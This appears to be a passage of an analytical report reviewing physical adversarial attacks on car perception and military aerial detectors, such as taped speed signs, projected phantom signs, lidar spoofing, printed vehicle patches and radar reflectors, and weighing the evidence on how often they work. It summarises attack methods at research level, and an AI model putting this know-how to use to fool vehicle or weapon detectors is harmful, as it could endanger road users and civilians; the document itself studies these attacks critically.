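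| Taped speed-limit sign | 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera | Staged tests | No percentage | The display showed 85 mph instead of 35, and the car accelerated |
| Phantoms | Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 driver aid | Projections, and a television screen on a campus road | One successful run in the filmed screen test | The Tesla braked or stopped; the Mobileye gave false notifications |

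The only precise percentages in the table come from the test that involved no driving system. The stop-sign researchers used a white-box attack, meaning they had full knowledge of their classifiers. They also cropped every tenth video frame to the sign before the classifier saw it, so the program never had to find the sign in a street. Three months later another group responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but later stickers did hide signs from detectors.

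Tencent's researchers broke into the software of a real car. They could not read the workings of its neural networks, but they could feed in images and see the resulting scores. They first targeted the network that turns on the wipers when it detects rain. Slightly altering an image file raised the rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, but they could not reproduce that pattern in front of the car, an example of the digital-to-physical gap. To get around this, they placed a television in front of the windscreen, showed one pattern after another and had the car score each one. An army could run the same kind of search with feedback on a captured drone.

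Tencent Keen Security Lab found that a few small stickers could make the car follow a lane that did not exist, while hiding a real lane line took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-hidden lines, which would make it good at completing a lane from fragments. If they were right, training the network to handle accidental flaws in lane markings had made it easier for an attacker to fake a lane.

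McAfee's researchers used optimisation to design four stickers that fooled their own webcam classifier, and the stickers also fooled the Tesla's camera. They then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. They ended with about two inches of electrical tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, a change anyone could have thought of without a computer.

The car sped up only if the driver double-tapped the lever to engage cruise control, and the testers braked well before it reached 85 mph. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that camera very limited.

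In the phantom tests, a flat picture fooled a car that carried sensors capable of detecting its lack of depth. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch screen. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. According to the project's own summary, 125 milliseconds was also long enough. The researchers think the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and accepted what the camera detected even when radar and ultrasound detected nothing. That policy should miss fewer real obstacles than requiring sensors to agree, as Tesla's braking did at Williston, but it makes a car easier to stop with a picture.

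### Stickers against cars on the market

A demonstration on one car may be weak evidence about others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported attacks that worked consistently in real driving, but only against one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both.

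The researchers chose three published methods for making a sign disappear and computed each on two openly available detectors. This gave them six sets of stickers for each of the five pairings of car and sign, and they drove each of the 30 combinations three times. They had no access to the carmakers' software, so the attacks were black-box.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than the ones the stickers were computed for. Both successful combinations involved a stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One used a method whose inventors had reported less than 20% success on such models.

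The 6.67% is an average over stickers, but an attacker who can test stickers beforehand will choose one that works better than average. By the definitions in the previous section, a better estimate of the sought-out error is the share of pairings that at least one sticker defeated, which is one in five, or 20%. Five pairings are too few to say much about cars in general.

The test conditions were also easy in some ways: the cars drove on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at the 5 mph speed limit there. Wang and colleagues measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when it should have, but did not test whether any car failed to stop.

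### From a missed frame to a missed sign

A car's camera takes many pictures of a sign as the car approaches. Most driving software uses tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, starts following an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it only after six consecutive frames without a detection. A sticker that hides the sign in scattered frames may therefore have no effect on the car.

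Ningfei Wang, who led the comparison of commercial cars, had already studied this in simulation. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used those rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and brakes. The attacks' average success rate against the detectors was as high as 71.2%, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

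The distance at which the sign was hidden explains this result. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Its detector still picked up one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker always registered the sign in time. Hiding the sign at greater distances, or once the car was already braking, did not prevent the car from stopping.

The stickers also account for very little of the 71.2%. That figure is an average over nine bands of distance, and beyond 20 metres the detector could not find even an unaltered stop sign. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign has a failure rate of about 66%, so the stickers added roughly five percentage points. An experiment meant to measure the gap between accidental and deliberate failure has to subtract the accidental failures, and a success rate quoted alone may still include them.

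Cars can still fail against a better attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues recomputed the stickers for the distances that matter to braking, and the rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 35 mph, one of the new signs caused a violation in every run. The old stickers' violation rate of zero also depended on how hard the car could brake. When the researchers limited the car to gentle braking at 35 mph, one of the old designs caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker and in 50% with the tracker from Autoware, another open driving program.

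Hiding a person was easier. The car hit the simulated pedestrian in about 47% of runs when the pedestrian wore an existing patterned T-shirt, and in about 82% when the shirt was redesigned. Neither study supports the general claim that attacks on detectors do not matter once the whole car is included.

Some commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory for longer than a tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each of four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three still reacted as though the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

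Suppose the approach contains *m* such moments and the attack works in each with independent probability *x*. Then:

- chance of hiding a real sign = *x*<sup>*m*</sup>
- chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *x* = 50% and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time. The researchers used a fuller version of this formula to rescore the three hiding methods against the same models used to compute the attacks. Success rates fell from 47–87% to 5–45%.

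The moments are not really independent, however. A pattern that suits a particular detector may work from every distance, and then memory does not help, because the car has no earlier detection to retain. Memory also fails to explain which cars resisted the stickers. The one car that dropped signs from memory immediately resisted all six sets, and the only car that any sticker fooled had a long memory. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, which seems about right. It could help explain why the stickers failed on the other three cars, but not why they failed on the car without lasting memory, whose detector was presumably different enough from the models used to design them.

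After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed. This would also weaken an attack that briefly stops the system from detecting an object. Some protection against accidents therefore also protects against attackers who are trying to hide something. But if an attacker makes a stop sign appear for an eighth of a second, keeping its history helps the attacker, because the system can continue to respond to the sign after it disappears.

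Other parts of a car can override the camera. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to attack three complete driving programs from a public competition. The attacker knew the neural network but not the rest of the program. Two of the programs compare the network's planned path with the next point on a GPS route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. Rules like this could cancel a steering error that a patch had caused in the network. Patches meant to stop the car carried over from one program to another more readily than patches meant to steer it. The researchers knew of no real product that runs any of the three programs, so the finding shows how such safeguards work but not how common they are in cars.

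### Lasers, mirrors and moving attackers

A sticker on a sign can mislead a camera but does not change the distance a lidar measures, which is one reason to give a car both sensors. How much the second sensor helps depends on which one the software gives more weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces each attack through the steps between the sensor and a collision. It lists two often unstated requirements for lidar attacks that make an object vanish: the lidar has to dominate the combined result, and the attacker has to keep up the interference almost continuously.

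Researchers have been working on the second requirement. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) describe a device they built that tracks a moving vehicle and aims laser pulses at its lidar. They report spoofing the lidar of a vehicle moving at 60 km/h. When they tested whether a vehicle would drive at an object the laser had hidden from it, they kept to 5 km/h to avoid damage. They used a private road at night, with a licensed driver on board.

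Other laser attacks change the position that the vehicle calculates by matching its scans to a map, rather than the objects it detects. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports what it calls the first such attack outside a simulation, on a lidar-equipped robot making a long journey. Earlier methods worked less well on streets with many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved the success rate there by changing the false points over time. It also offers a defence, which checks the lidar's position estimate against inertial sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion and that a laser cannot reach. The detector is not at fault in these cases, just as it is not when a drone receives a false navigation signal, so they do not show how often a detector can be fooled.

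*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors, which need no electronics, can redirect a lidar's beams so that real objects disappear or false ones appear. The evidence comes from controlled tests on a real sensor and from simulated driving. These experiments make Manaugh's idea of using mirrors against military robots look more practical.

Two attacks use patterns on another car to mislead the victim's driving system. The system in *Beyond Crash* (2026) displays computed patterns on a vehicle driving ahead of the victim. It continually estimates the victim's position and switches patterns to lead the victim to a destination the attacker chose. In simulation, this worked on 34 of 39 routes (87%). The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) needs only a fixed pattern on the attacker's car. The pattern shifts the box that the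 victim's software draws around that car, so the car seems to be cutting in and the victim brakes.

An opponent who watches the target and adapts is more like a military enemy than a sticker on a pole is. But as attacks get more ambitious, the tests resemble real traffic less, mostly for ethical reasons. Researchers can't responsibly send a stranger's car into the wrong lane at 50 mph to see how often an attack works. McAfee's testers braked, Nassi and colleagues put a television in the road instead of hacking a billboard, and the commercial cars drove on a roof at walking pace. Physical tests in such settings can measure the detector's error fairly well, but whether that error would cause a crash usually has to be estimated in a simulator.

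### Opponents in real traffic

Some people deliberately interfere with self-driving cars. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco from a group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis to protest against their spread in the city. A car with a cone on it would stop until someone removed the cone. The group encouraged others to join in.

The cones are poor evidence about deception, though, because there really was a cone on the car. A car with an unexpected object on its bonnet arguably ought to stop. If the software reported an obstruction, it was right, and the activists had blocked the car without causing a recognition error. The cones do show that people with a grievance against robotaxis chose a method that needed no knowledge of neural networks and was unlikely to injure anyone.

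It is harder to establish whether anyone has maliciously attacked a car's perception in traffic. Tesla told Tencent's researchers in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the work in their report. The preprint of *Phantom of the ADAS* said in 2020 that attackers had not yet used such methods in the wild. McAfee called its work "highly academic" that year, and its head of research told Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* that he was not predicting that attackers would drive cars off the road. Tesla had an obvious interest in playing down the threat, but the researchers had some interest in playing it up. All of these statements are at least six years old, however, and there were far fewer robotaxis to attack then.

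Crash data would not settle the question either. A robotaxi that stops because someone has put a cone on it hits nothing, so there is no collision to report. Nassi and colleagues point out that a phantom leaves nothing behind for investigators to find. If a false stop sign on a billboard made a robotaxi brake and the car behind ran into it, the crash would look like every other rear-end collision in Cummings's largest category, "possible false detection". There is no reason to think that any of the crashes she counted happened this way, but to rule it out, someone would have to examine the car's video and know to look at the billboard.

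### Comparing accidents with attacks

The number of failures deception causes depends on how often somebody tries it and how often an attempt works. Road tests measure how often an attempt works. Crash records also reflect how often people try, and attempts on roads are very rare.

Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose a car misses one ordinary stop sign in 10,000, and a good sticker makes it miss one in five. The sticker makes a miss 2,000 times as likely. But if only one sign in a million has a sticker, ordinary signs account for 500 times as many misses as stickered ones, and anyone reading the crash record would conclude that deception hardly matters. If an enemy altered half of a weapon's targets and each alteration worked as often as the sticker, deception would cause misses at 1,000 times the ordinary rate.

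Testing the objection would require showing the same product the same object many times, with and without the deception. The test of commercial cars comes closest. The cars read the sign in all 15 runs with unaltered signs and failed in six of the 90 runs with stickers. All six failures involved one car and the stop sign. That car read the plain stop sign in all three runs, but missed it in all six runs with the two successful stickers. This shows that a sticker designed on someone else's model can make a product miss a sign it otherwise reads.

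The experiment does not give a ratio between the failure rate with stickers and the ordinary miss rate. If the 15 successful runs count as independent trials, they are consistent with an ordinary miss rate from zero to about 18%, a range that includes the overall failure rate with stickers, which was under 7%. Measuring an ordinary rate as low as one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of runs, which is feasible for a company with a fleet but not for a university team with a rented car.

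The lack of motive on roads also means that published success rates could understate or overstate how well attacks would work in war. Nobody outside a few laboratories has had a reason to spend months defeating one model of car, so the rates may be well below what a determined opponent could reach. Carmakers have had equally little reason to defend against such attacks. McAfee says that after it reported the tape trick, neither Tesla nor Mobileye had plans to fix the cameras already on the road, although Mobileye said that its newer versions dealt with the problem. A military developer who expected the trick to be used often would probably not have left the old cameras in service.

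## Tests of attacks on detectors that look down from the air

Road tests also differ from war in camera position. A car comes within a few metres of a sign, while a drone looks down on a truck from tens or thousands of metres away, at an angle the truck's crew cannot choose, and the truck may never fill more than a few dozen pixels. The closest public substitute for the measurement in the objection's fifth step is therefore a small group of experiments with drones, tall buildings and model vehicles. Their results conflict on whether printed patterns work.

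### A Jeep in the desert

The broadest of these studies is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, published in 2022 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that often works for the Pentagon. It describes a scenario in which one side searches for a valuable enemy vehicle using camera images, radar images and intercepted radio, while the other side tries to keep it hidden. The detectors in the study are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments about cost and practicality are less dated.

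For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert. A drone filmed the Jeep with and without printed adversarial patches, from up to 400 feet (122 metres). They ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The attack was white-box.

In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. The printed patches worked only when the camera was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because from higher up it could not capture the pattern clearly.

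The gap between the digital and physical results is large, but printing may explain only part of it. The digital tests added patches to the image collections the detectors had been trained on, while the printed patches were tested in a desert. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes, none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. A patch can lose its effect in unfamiliar surroundings even if it is printed perfectly. Adding the same patches digitally to the desert video would have separated the effect of printing from that of the setting, but RAND describes no such test and gives no success rate for the printed patches.

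Even at low heights, the patches did not fully hide the Jeep. In the published example from 100 feet, the detectors drew two boxes on parts of the Jeep instead of one box around it. A scoring program may count that as a failure because neither box fits, but a person checking the screen would still look at the right spot.

Height matters mainly through its effect on the image. An object of length *L* at distance *d* fills about

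*L*<sub>px</sub> = *f* *L* / *d*

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If *f* is 700, which is roughly right for a small drone, a two-metre patch fills 46 pixels from 100 feet and only 11 from 400 feet. Zhang and colleagues reason that at real surveillance distances a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule out moving vehicles. That holds for a camera with the same lens. A camera at 25,000 feet with a lens 250 times as long would record the patch at 46 pixels again.

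A longer lens only partly helps the attacker, though. The details of a patch are finer than the outline of a truck, so as the distance grows, blur destroys the pattern before it hides the truck. Over some range of distances, the detector can still recognise the truck but the patch no longer works. That range began at about 100 feet in RAND's trial, but would begin at a different distance for another camera.

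### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's other argument against patches on moving vehicles applies at any height. If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a clever program could build an accurate track of the vehicle from those detections.

According to a note, this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that detecting the vehicle in one frame does not change the chance of detecting it in the next. Without that assumption, the average would still be one frame in 100, but the detections might not be spread out. Five minutes of video contain 9,000 frames, so the detector finds the vehicle in 90 of them. If the errors are independent, the drone will almost never lose the vehicle for more than half a minute. If they are correlated, all 90 detections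 could come in one unbroken run, perhaps because the vehicle rounds a bend and sunlight glares off the patch. The drone would then detect the vehicle for three seconds and miss it for the other 297.

Results from consecutive video frames are unlikely to be independent, because the vehicle, the patch, the angle and the light hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. In the test of commercial cars, the two sets of stickers that fooled a car did so in every run.

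Independent errors do not always favour the drone either, because how well a 99% patch protects a vehicle also depends on the drone's tracking rule. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo software starts following an object only after four detections in a row. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a detection, that takes about 101 million frames on average, or 39 days of video. With 90 detections in an unbroken run, the same tracker would start almost at once. RAND's figure therefore holds only if the tracker can use isolated detections without building tracks from isolated false alarms.

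### Cheap tricks against radar and voice recognition

RAND's radar test used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected as the sensor moves and can work at night. The test's decoy was a corner reflector, a cheap metal object that appears as a bright spot because it sends radar pulses back towards their source. Zhang and colleagues simulated the echo of a reflector one foot wide and added it to the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images.

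The detector's score was its mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100% how well it found vehicles and identified each as one of ten types.

| Radar images | Mean average precision |
| --- | --- |
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Nobody had optimised this reflector against the detector, so this report classes it as ordinary deception. It still cut the detector's score by almost half. RAND nevertheless considers reflectors a poor tactic, because retraining the detector cancels their effect and a bright spot attracts attention. RAND did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle's echo completely.

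Retraining helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update can take hours, but they call the time needed to detect an attack "highly variable" and say it depends on luck and spot checks. A detector gives no alert when it misses a vehicle, so in the cycle of repainting and retraining described earlier for the striped trucks, much of the developers' delay may come before they start retraining.

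The third test used a program that identifies speakers from their voices. It was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. An optimised attack, which added computed noise too faint for people to notice, lowered this to 70%. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate by 10%, which according to RAND people cannot hear, lowered it to 32%.

This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the optimised attack was designed to make speech-transcription programs produce errors, which RAND found it could do every time. RAND tried it on speaker identification partly because few suitable transcription programs were available. The 70% therefore shows how well the attack carried over to another task, and a pattern computed against the speaker-identification program might have done much better. But the optimised attack also failed when RAND played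 it through the air into a microphone, and an army can lower a sampling rate without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, partly because cruder methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. This makes the objection's fifth step harder to defend but only slightly weakens the other four. An army that prefers nets or reflectors may never use the computed patterns tested in experiments.

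### Combining sensors as a defence

Radars and radio receivers do not register the colours of a printed patch, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor. The protection this gives depends on the rule for combining them.

In the invented example below, each of three sensors independently detects 90% of real trucks and reports a truck at 5% of empty places. A sensor the enemy has fooled detects no trucks.

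| Rule for reporting a truck | Misses, no deception | Misses, one sensor fooled | Misses, two sensors fooled | False alarms at empty places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| At least two detect it | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | 0.7% |
| All three detect it | 27% | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

The middle rule, a majority vote, seems a reasonable compromise if the sensors fail independently, as assumed in the table. If all three miss the same 10% of trucks, voting misses 10% instead of 2.8%.

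Different kinds of sensor can fail together, because a scene that is unusual for one can be unusual for another. RAND uses the Uber crash in Tempe to warn about this. On its reading, two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

The crash supports the warning only indirectly. RAND infers that Uber's software trusted individual sensors as their detections appeared instead of combining them, so no vote took place. RAND recommends a system that keeps a running record of the objects around it and matches each new detection to that record, even if the object's classification has changed. Uber made a similar fix after the crash.

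RAND tested its sensors separately and did not test any way of combining them. The case for combining them as a defence is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and one road accident. It is also strongest against printed patches, which affect only cameras. All three sensors may miss a truck parked under a metal roof with its radio off.

### Patches on real cars

A year before RAND's report, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) described printed patches that worked from above 30 metres, the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. The researchers computed the patterns to fool an aerial car detector based on YOLOv3, a widely used public model. They filmed patched cars in a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

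One design was a sheet for the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three long strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern without changing the car. In one example, the strips lowered the detector's score for a car from 0.914 to 0.288.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare the same two designs and find that the better one depends on the kind of test. When they inserted the patterns into image files, the strips reduced the detector's score by 86% and the roof sheet by 73%, but the roof sheet did better in the physical results. They suggest that strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement or a change of viewpoint can spoil the effect, while a sheet on the roof stays with the car.

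Only the digital experiments in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper are new evidence, however, because the physical results come from an earlier paper by Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee describe printing and filming the patches, but they credit the physical values in their table to Du and colleagues. Those values and the numbers of video frames all match the earlier paper. Du and colleagues had already reported that the strips did better digitally and the sheet did better outdoors.

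The physical score is the detector's average score for a car with the patch, divided by its average score for the same car without it. This ratio does not show how often the detector misses the car. Suppose the unpatched car scores 0.9 in every frame and the detection threshold is 0.5. If the patched car scores 0.45 in every frame, the ratio is 0.5 and the detector always misses the car. If the patched car scores 0.9 in half of the frames and zero in the rest, the ratio is still 0.5, but the detector misses the car only half of the time.

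The table below converts Du and colleagues' results into reductions in score. The digital and physical measures average the scores slightly differently, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Scene and height | Patch | Digital reduction | Digital reduction from a random pattern | Physical reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street, 40 m | Roof sheet | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, 40 m | Strips around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
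| Car park, 60 m | Roof sheet | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, at 40 metres, the roof sheet was almost as effective on a real car as in image files, while the other design lost much of its effect in the same street. The gap between digital and physical results therefore varies between attacks, and no single correction can be applied to all of them.

The same cars also allow a rough comparison of heights. In sunlight, the roof sheet reduced the grey car's score by 75% on the street and by 49% in the car park, which was viewed from 60 metres. For the white car, the reductions were 71% and 25%. The patch was much less effective from 60 metres, as expected from RAND's argument about scale, although the two scenes and their patches also differed in other ways.

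A more serious doubt comes from the fourth column of the table, which shows that a random pattern with no optimisation reduced the scores in image files by 22% to 51%. This happened because anything that covers part of a roof makes the car look less like the cars in the training data. Nobody printed a random pattern and put it on a car. In the physical test in the car park, the grey car's score fell by 49%, about as much as with a random pattern in image files, so a plain sheet of coloured paper might have worked as well.

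The evidence that the strips work poorly outdoors comes from only two cars in one street. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that physical attacks with patterns placed around the target, instead of on it, were strong and carried over well between detectors. Patterns on the ground may therefore work better than the street test suggests.

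### A printed decal on a model vehicle

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, included the missing control in most of their tests by comparing each computed decal with an ordinary one of the same size. They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce, and limited their main decal to those.

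Most of their evidence comes from a simulated city, where they tested four detectors and several segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They counted only vehicles that a model had found when they had no decal. The computed decals made the detectors lose 2.9% to 6.8% of those vehicles, but the ordinary decal made them lose 1.1% to 4.9%. The optimised pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points to the detectors' losses, though it added almost 60 against one segmentation model.

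Height again had a strong effect. Seen from almost directly above, the decal defeated one segmentation model on 69% of vehicles from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but on under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate also fell as the camera moved away from directly overhead, and was zero beyond 60 degrees.

In another test, the researchers computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 vehicle images, and every one defeated the segmentation model. A single decal meant to work for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded on 42% of the same images. The 42% figure is more relevant because an attacker can't change a real truck's paint to suit the angle a drone approaches from. That figure comes from favourable overhead views.

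For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to imitate a drone's height. They took 24 pairs of pictures, with the decal in one picture of each pair and not in the other. In 21 pairs, the imitated height was within the range they had simulated, about 21 to 49 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all 42 of those pictures, with or without the decal.

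Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>21</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup> = 0.133

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead. Even if that prediction were exactly right, the researchers would have seen no successes about one time in 15. They say that their test did not detect transfer from simulation to print, but that they cannot distinguish a complete failure to transfer from the simulated rate.

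Even the 0.133 bound may be too low, for the same reason that RAND's 3.3 seconds is uncertain. The 21 pairs came from only seven independent camera poses, and attacks tested from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together. One pose produced nearly all of the small average drop in the detector's confidence. If each pose counts as one attempt, the bound rises to 1 − 0.05<sup>1/7</sup>, or about 0.35.

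The researchers left out three pairs taken from closer than the simulated range. Without the decal, the detector found the vehicle in two of these. The decal worked in one of those two, lowering the score from 0.570 to 0.356. This is only one picture, but it fits the general finding that patches work best from close up. The researchers also warn against treating their bound as a limit on how well decals would work on full-size vehicles outdoors.

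### Why the tests disagree

| Physical test | Height | Images used to compute the patch | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 122 m | Apparently existing collections from other places | No effect above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | 40 m and 60 m | Photographs of the same street and car park | Score reduced by 25% to 80% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 21 to 49 m, imitated with models | A simulated city | No vehicle hidden in 21 pairs |

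Camera height explains much of the variation within each study but not the disagreement between studies. The patches that worked best outdoors were filmed from 40 metres, but the patches in the desert had stopped working by that height. Differences in lens, resolution and patch size could explain this, because the number of pixels the pattern fills matters more than the height.

Controls explain another part of the disagreement. Du and colleagues did not use a printed control, so some of the success they reported may come from covering the roof with anything at all. They also measured reductions in score, while Shrestha and colleagues counted vehicles that the detector stopped detecting. An attack that left a white car in the car park with 75% of its score would count as a partial success by the first measure and probably as a failure by the second. The different measures do not fully explain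 the disagreement, because a fall from 0.914 to 0.288 would count as a success by both.

All three physical tests were white-box, meaning the attackers had access to the model, but they differed in what the attackers knew about the place. Du and colleagues computed each patch from hundreds of photographs taken from the planned height over the street or car park where they would use it. An army defending a depot could photograph its own roads in the same way, but a truck crew driving through unfamiliar country could not.

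Few armies would have the enemy's model. RAND measured how much less effective an attack is without it, using small pictures in which the attacker could change every pixel. A white-box attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and a black-box attack reduced it to 18%. The difference is small, but the black-box attacker trained a substitute model on very similar pictures, and both attacks were digital. The test of commercial cars, where only two of 30 combinations worked, suggests that black-box attacks can lose far more of their effectiveness when the pattern is printed.

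The literature may also contain fewer separate results than it appears to. Shrestha and colleagues say that two independent studies make a real gap between simulation and print more plausible. One, by Woo and Lee, takes its physical values from the earlier street and car-park tests, which Shrestha and colleagues also cite as evidence that patches do transfer. The other, by a group led by Hartnett, a co-author of RAND's report, may describe the same Jeep trial. Zhang and colleagues report that they could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the results were "likely cherry-picked".

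### How much of the missing measurement they supply

Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles that a model found unaided, which excluded accidental misses. Their success rates therefore correspond to the boundary error defined earlier, which the crash record leaves out, but only for one kind of change and for vehicles that the model could find. In the same simulated city, the optimised pattern added under three percentage points to the success rate against the detectors and almost 60 against one segmentation model, so no single factor from these tests could convert a rate of accidental failure into a rate under attack.

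The tests also cover only one of the methods of deception an army could use. None of the camera tests compared a computed patch with a camouflage net over the same vehicle, although a net is easier to obtain and requires no knowledge of the detector. An enemy free to choose would use whichever worked better, so a weapon could still be deceived often even if patches rarely succeed.

The tests used public models, and the physical targets were a Jeep, ordinary cars and toys. A military developer might have trained its detector on disguised vehicles, which would make these attacks less effective. It might also have had few pictures of enemy vehicles to train on, which could make the detector easier to fool. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

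The fifth step is therefore overstated. Physical research on adversarial examples can measure how well a particular pattern hides a particular vehicle from a known model, and at 40 metres the pattern sometimes works quite well. This research has not measured the difference between accidental and deliberately caused failures in a weapon's detector, and most of it concerns vehicles that detectors miss. RAND left decoys out of its study, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference, and neither of the 2026 papers tested whether a fake vehicle could make a detector report a real one.

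## Whether deception causes missed targets or wrongful strikes

The objection's fourth step, that crash evidence understates how often a weapon's detector would fail, does not distinguish between missing an enemy truck and striking a bus full of civilians. These errors harm different people, and an enemy usually has much more reason to cause the first.

### Who suffers from each error

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Jonathan Kwik, who studies international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, sorts countermeasures against military AI into strategies according to the error their user hopes to cause. The table shows whom each strategy harms.

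| Error | Who suffers | Does a deceiver usually want it? | Kwik's strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed target | The weapon's user | Yes | False negative |
| Munition spent on a decoy | The weapon's user | Yes | Agnostic false positive |
| Strike on bystanders near a decoy | Civilians, often on the deceiver's own side | Rarely, but the deceiver may accept it | Agnostic false positive |
| Strike on a civilian taken for a target | Civilians | No, in most cases | None, unless somebody arranged it |
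| Strike steered onto a third party | Civilians, or the weapon user's own troops | Sometimes, but it is hard to arrange | Civilian or military false positive |

"Agnostic" means that the deceiver does not care what the weapon hits, as long as it is not the real target. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets. The same deception can therefore waste a munition or kill bystanders, depending on who is near where the bomb lands.

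His remaining strategy, "random drop", is to lower a weapon's accuracy by any means that works, such as using smoke against a guided bomb. It can cause any of the errors in the table, and it succeeds if the user stops trusting the weapon and withdraws it.

Kwik notes that a specific error is harder to cause than an arbitrary one. A crew hiding a truck succeeds whether the detector reports a shed, a tree or nothing, but someone who wants a drone to hit a particular bus has to make the detector label that bus as a target at the right moment. The nets, tyres, inflatable tanks and striped trucks described earlier all seem meant to cause a miss or make the enemy waste a munition.

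Some opponents might still want to trick an autonomous weapon into striking civilians. Kwik imagines such a case in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a short article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point. An army occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its opponent prints turtle figurines with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle, and a vendor gives them away at the market. The guns shoot dozens of people carrying the figurines home, and the outcry forces the army to withdraw the guns.

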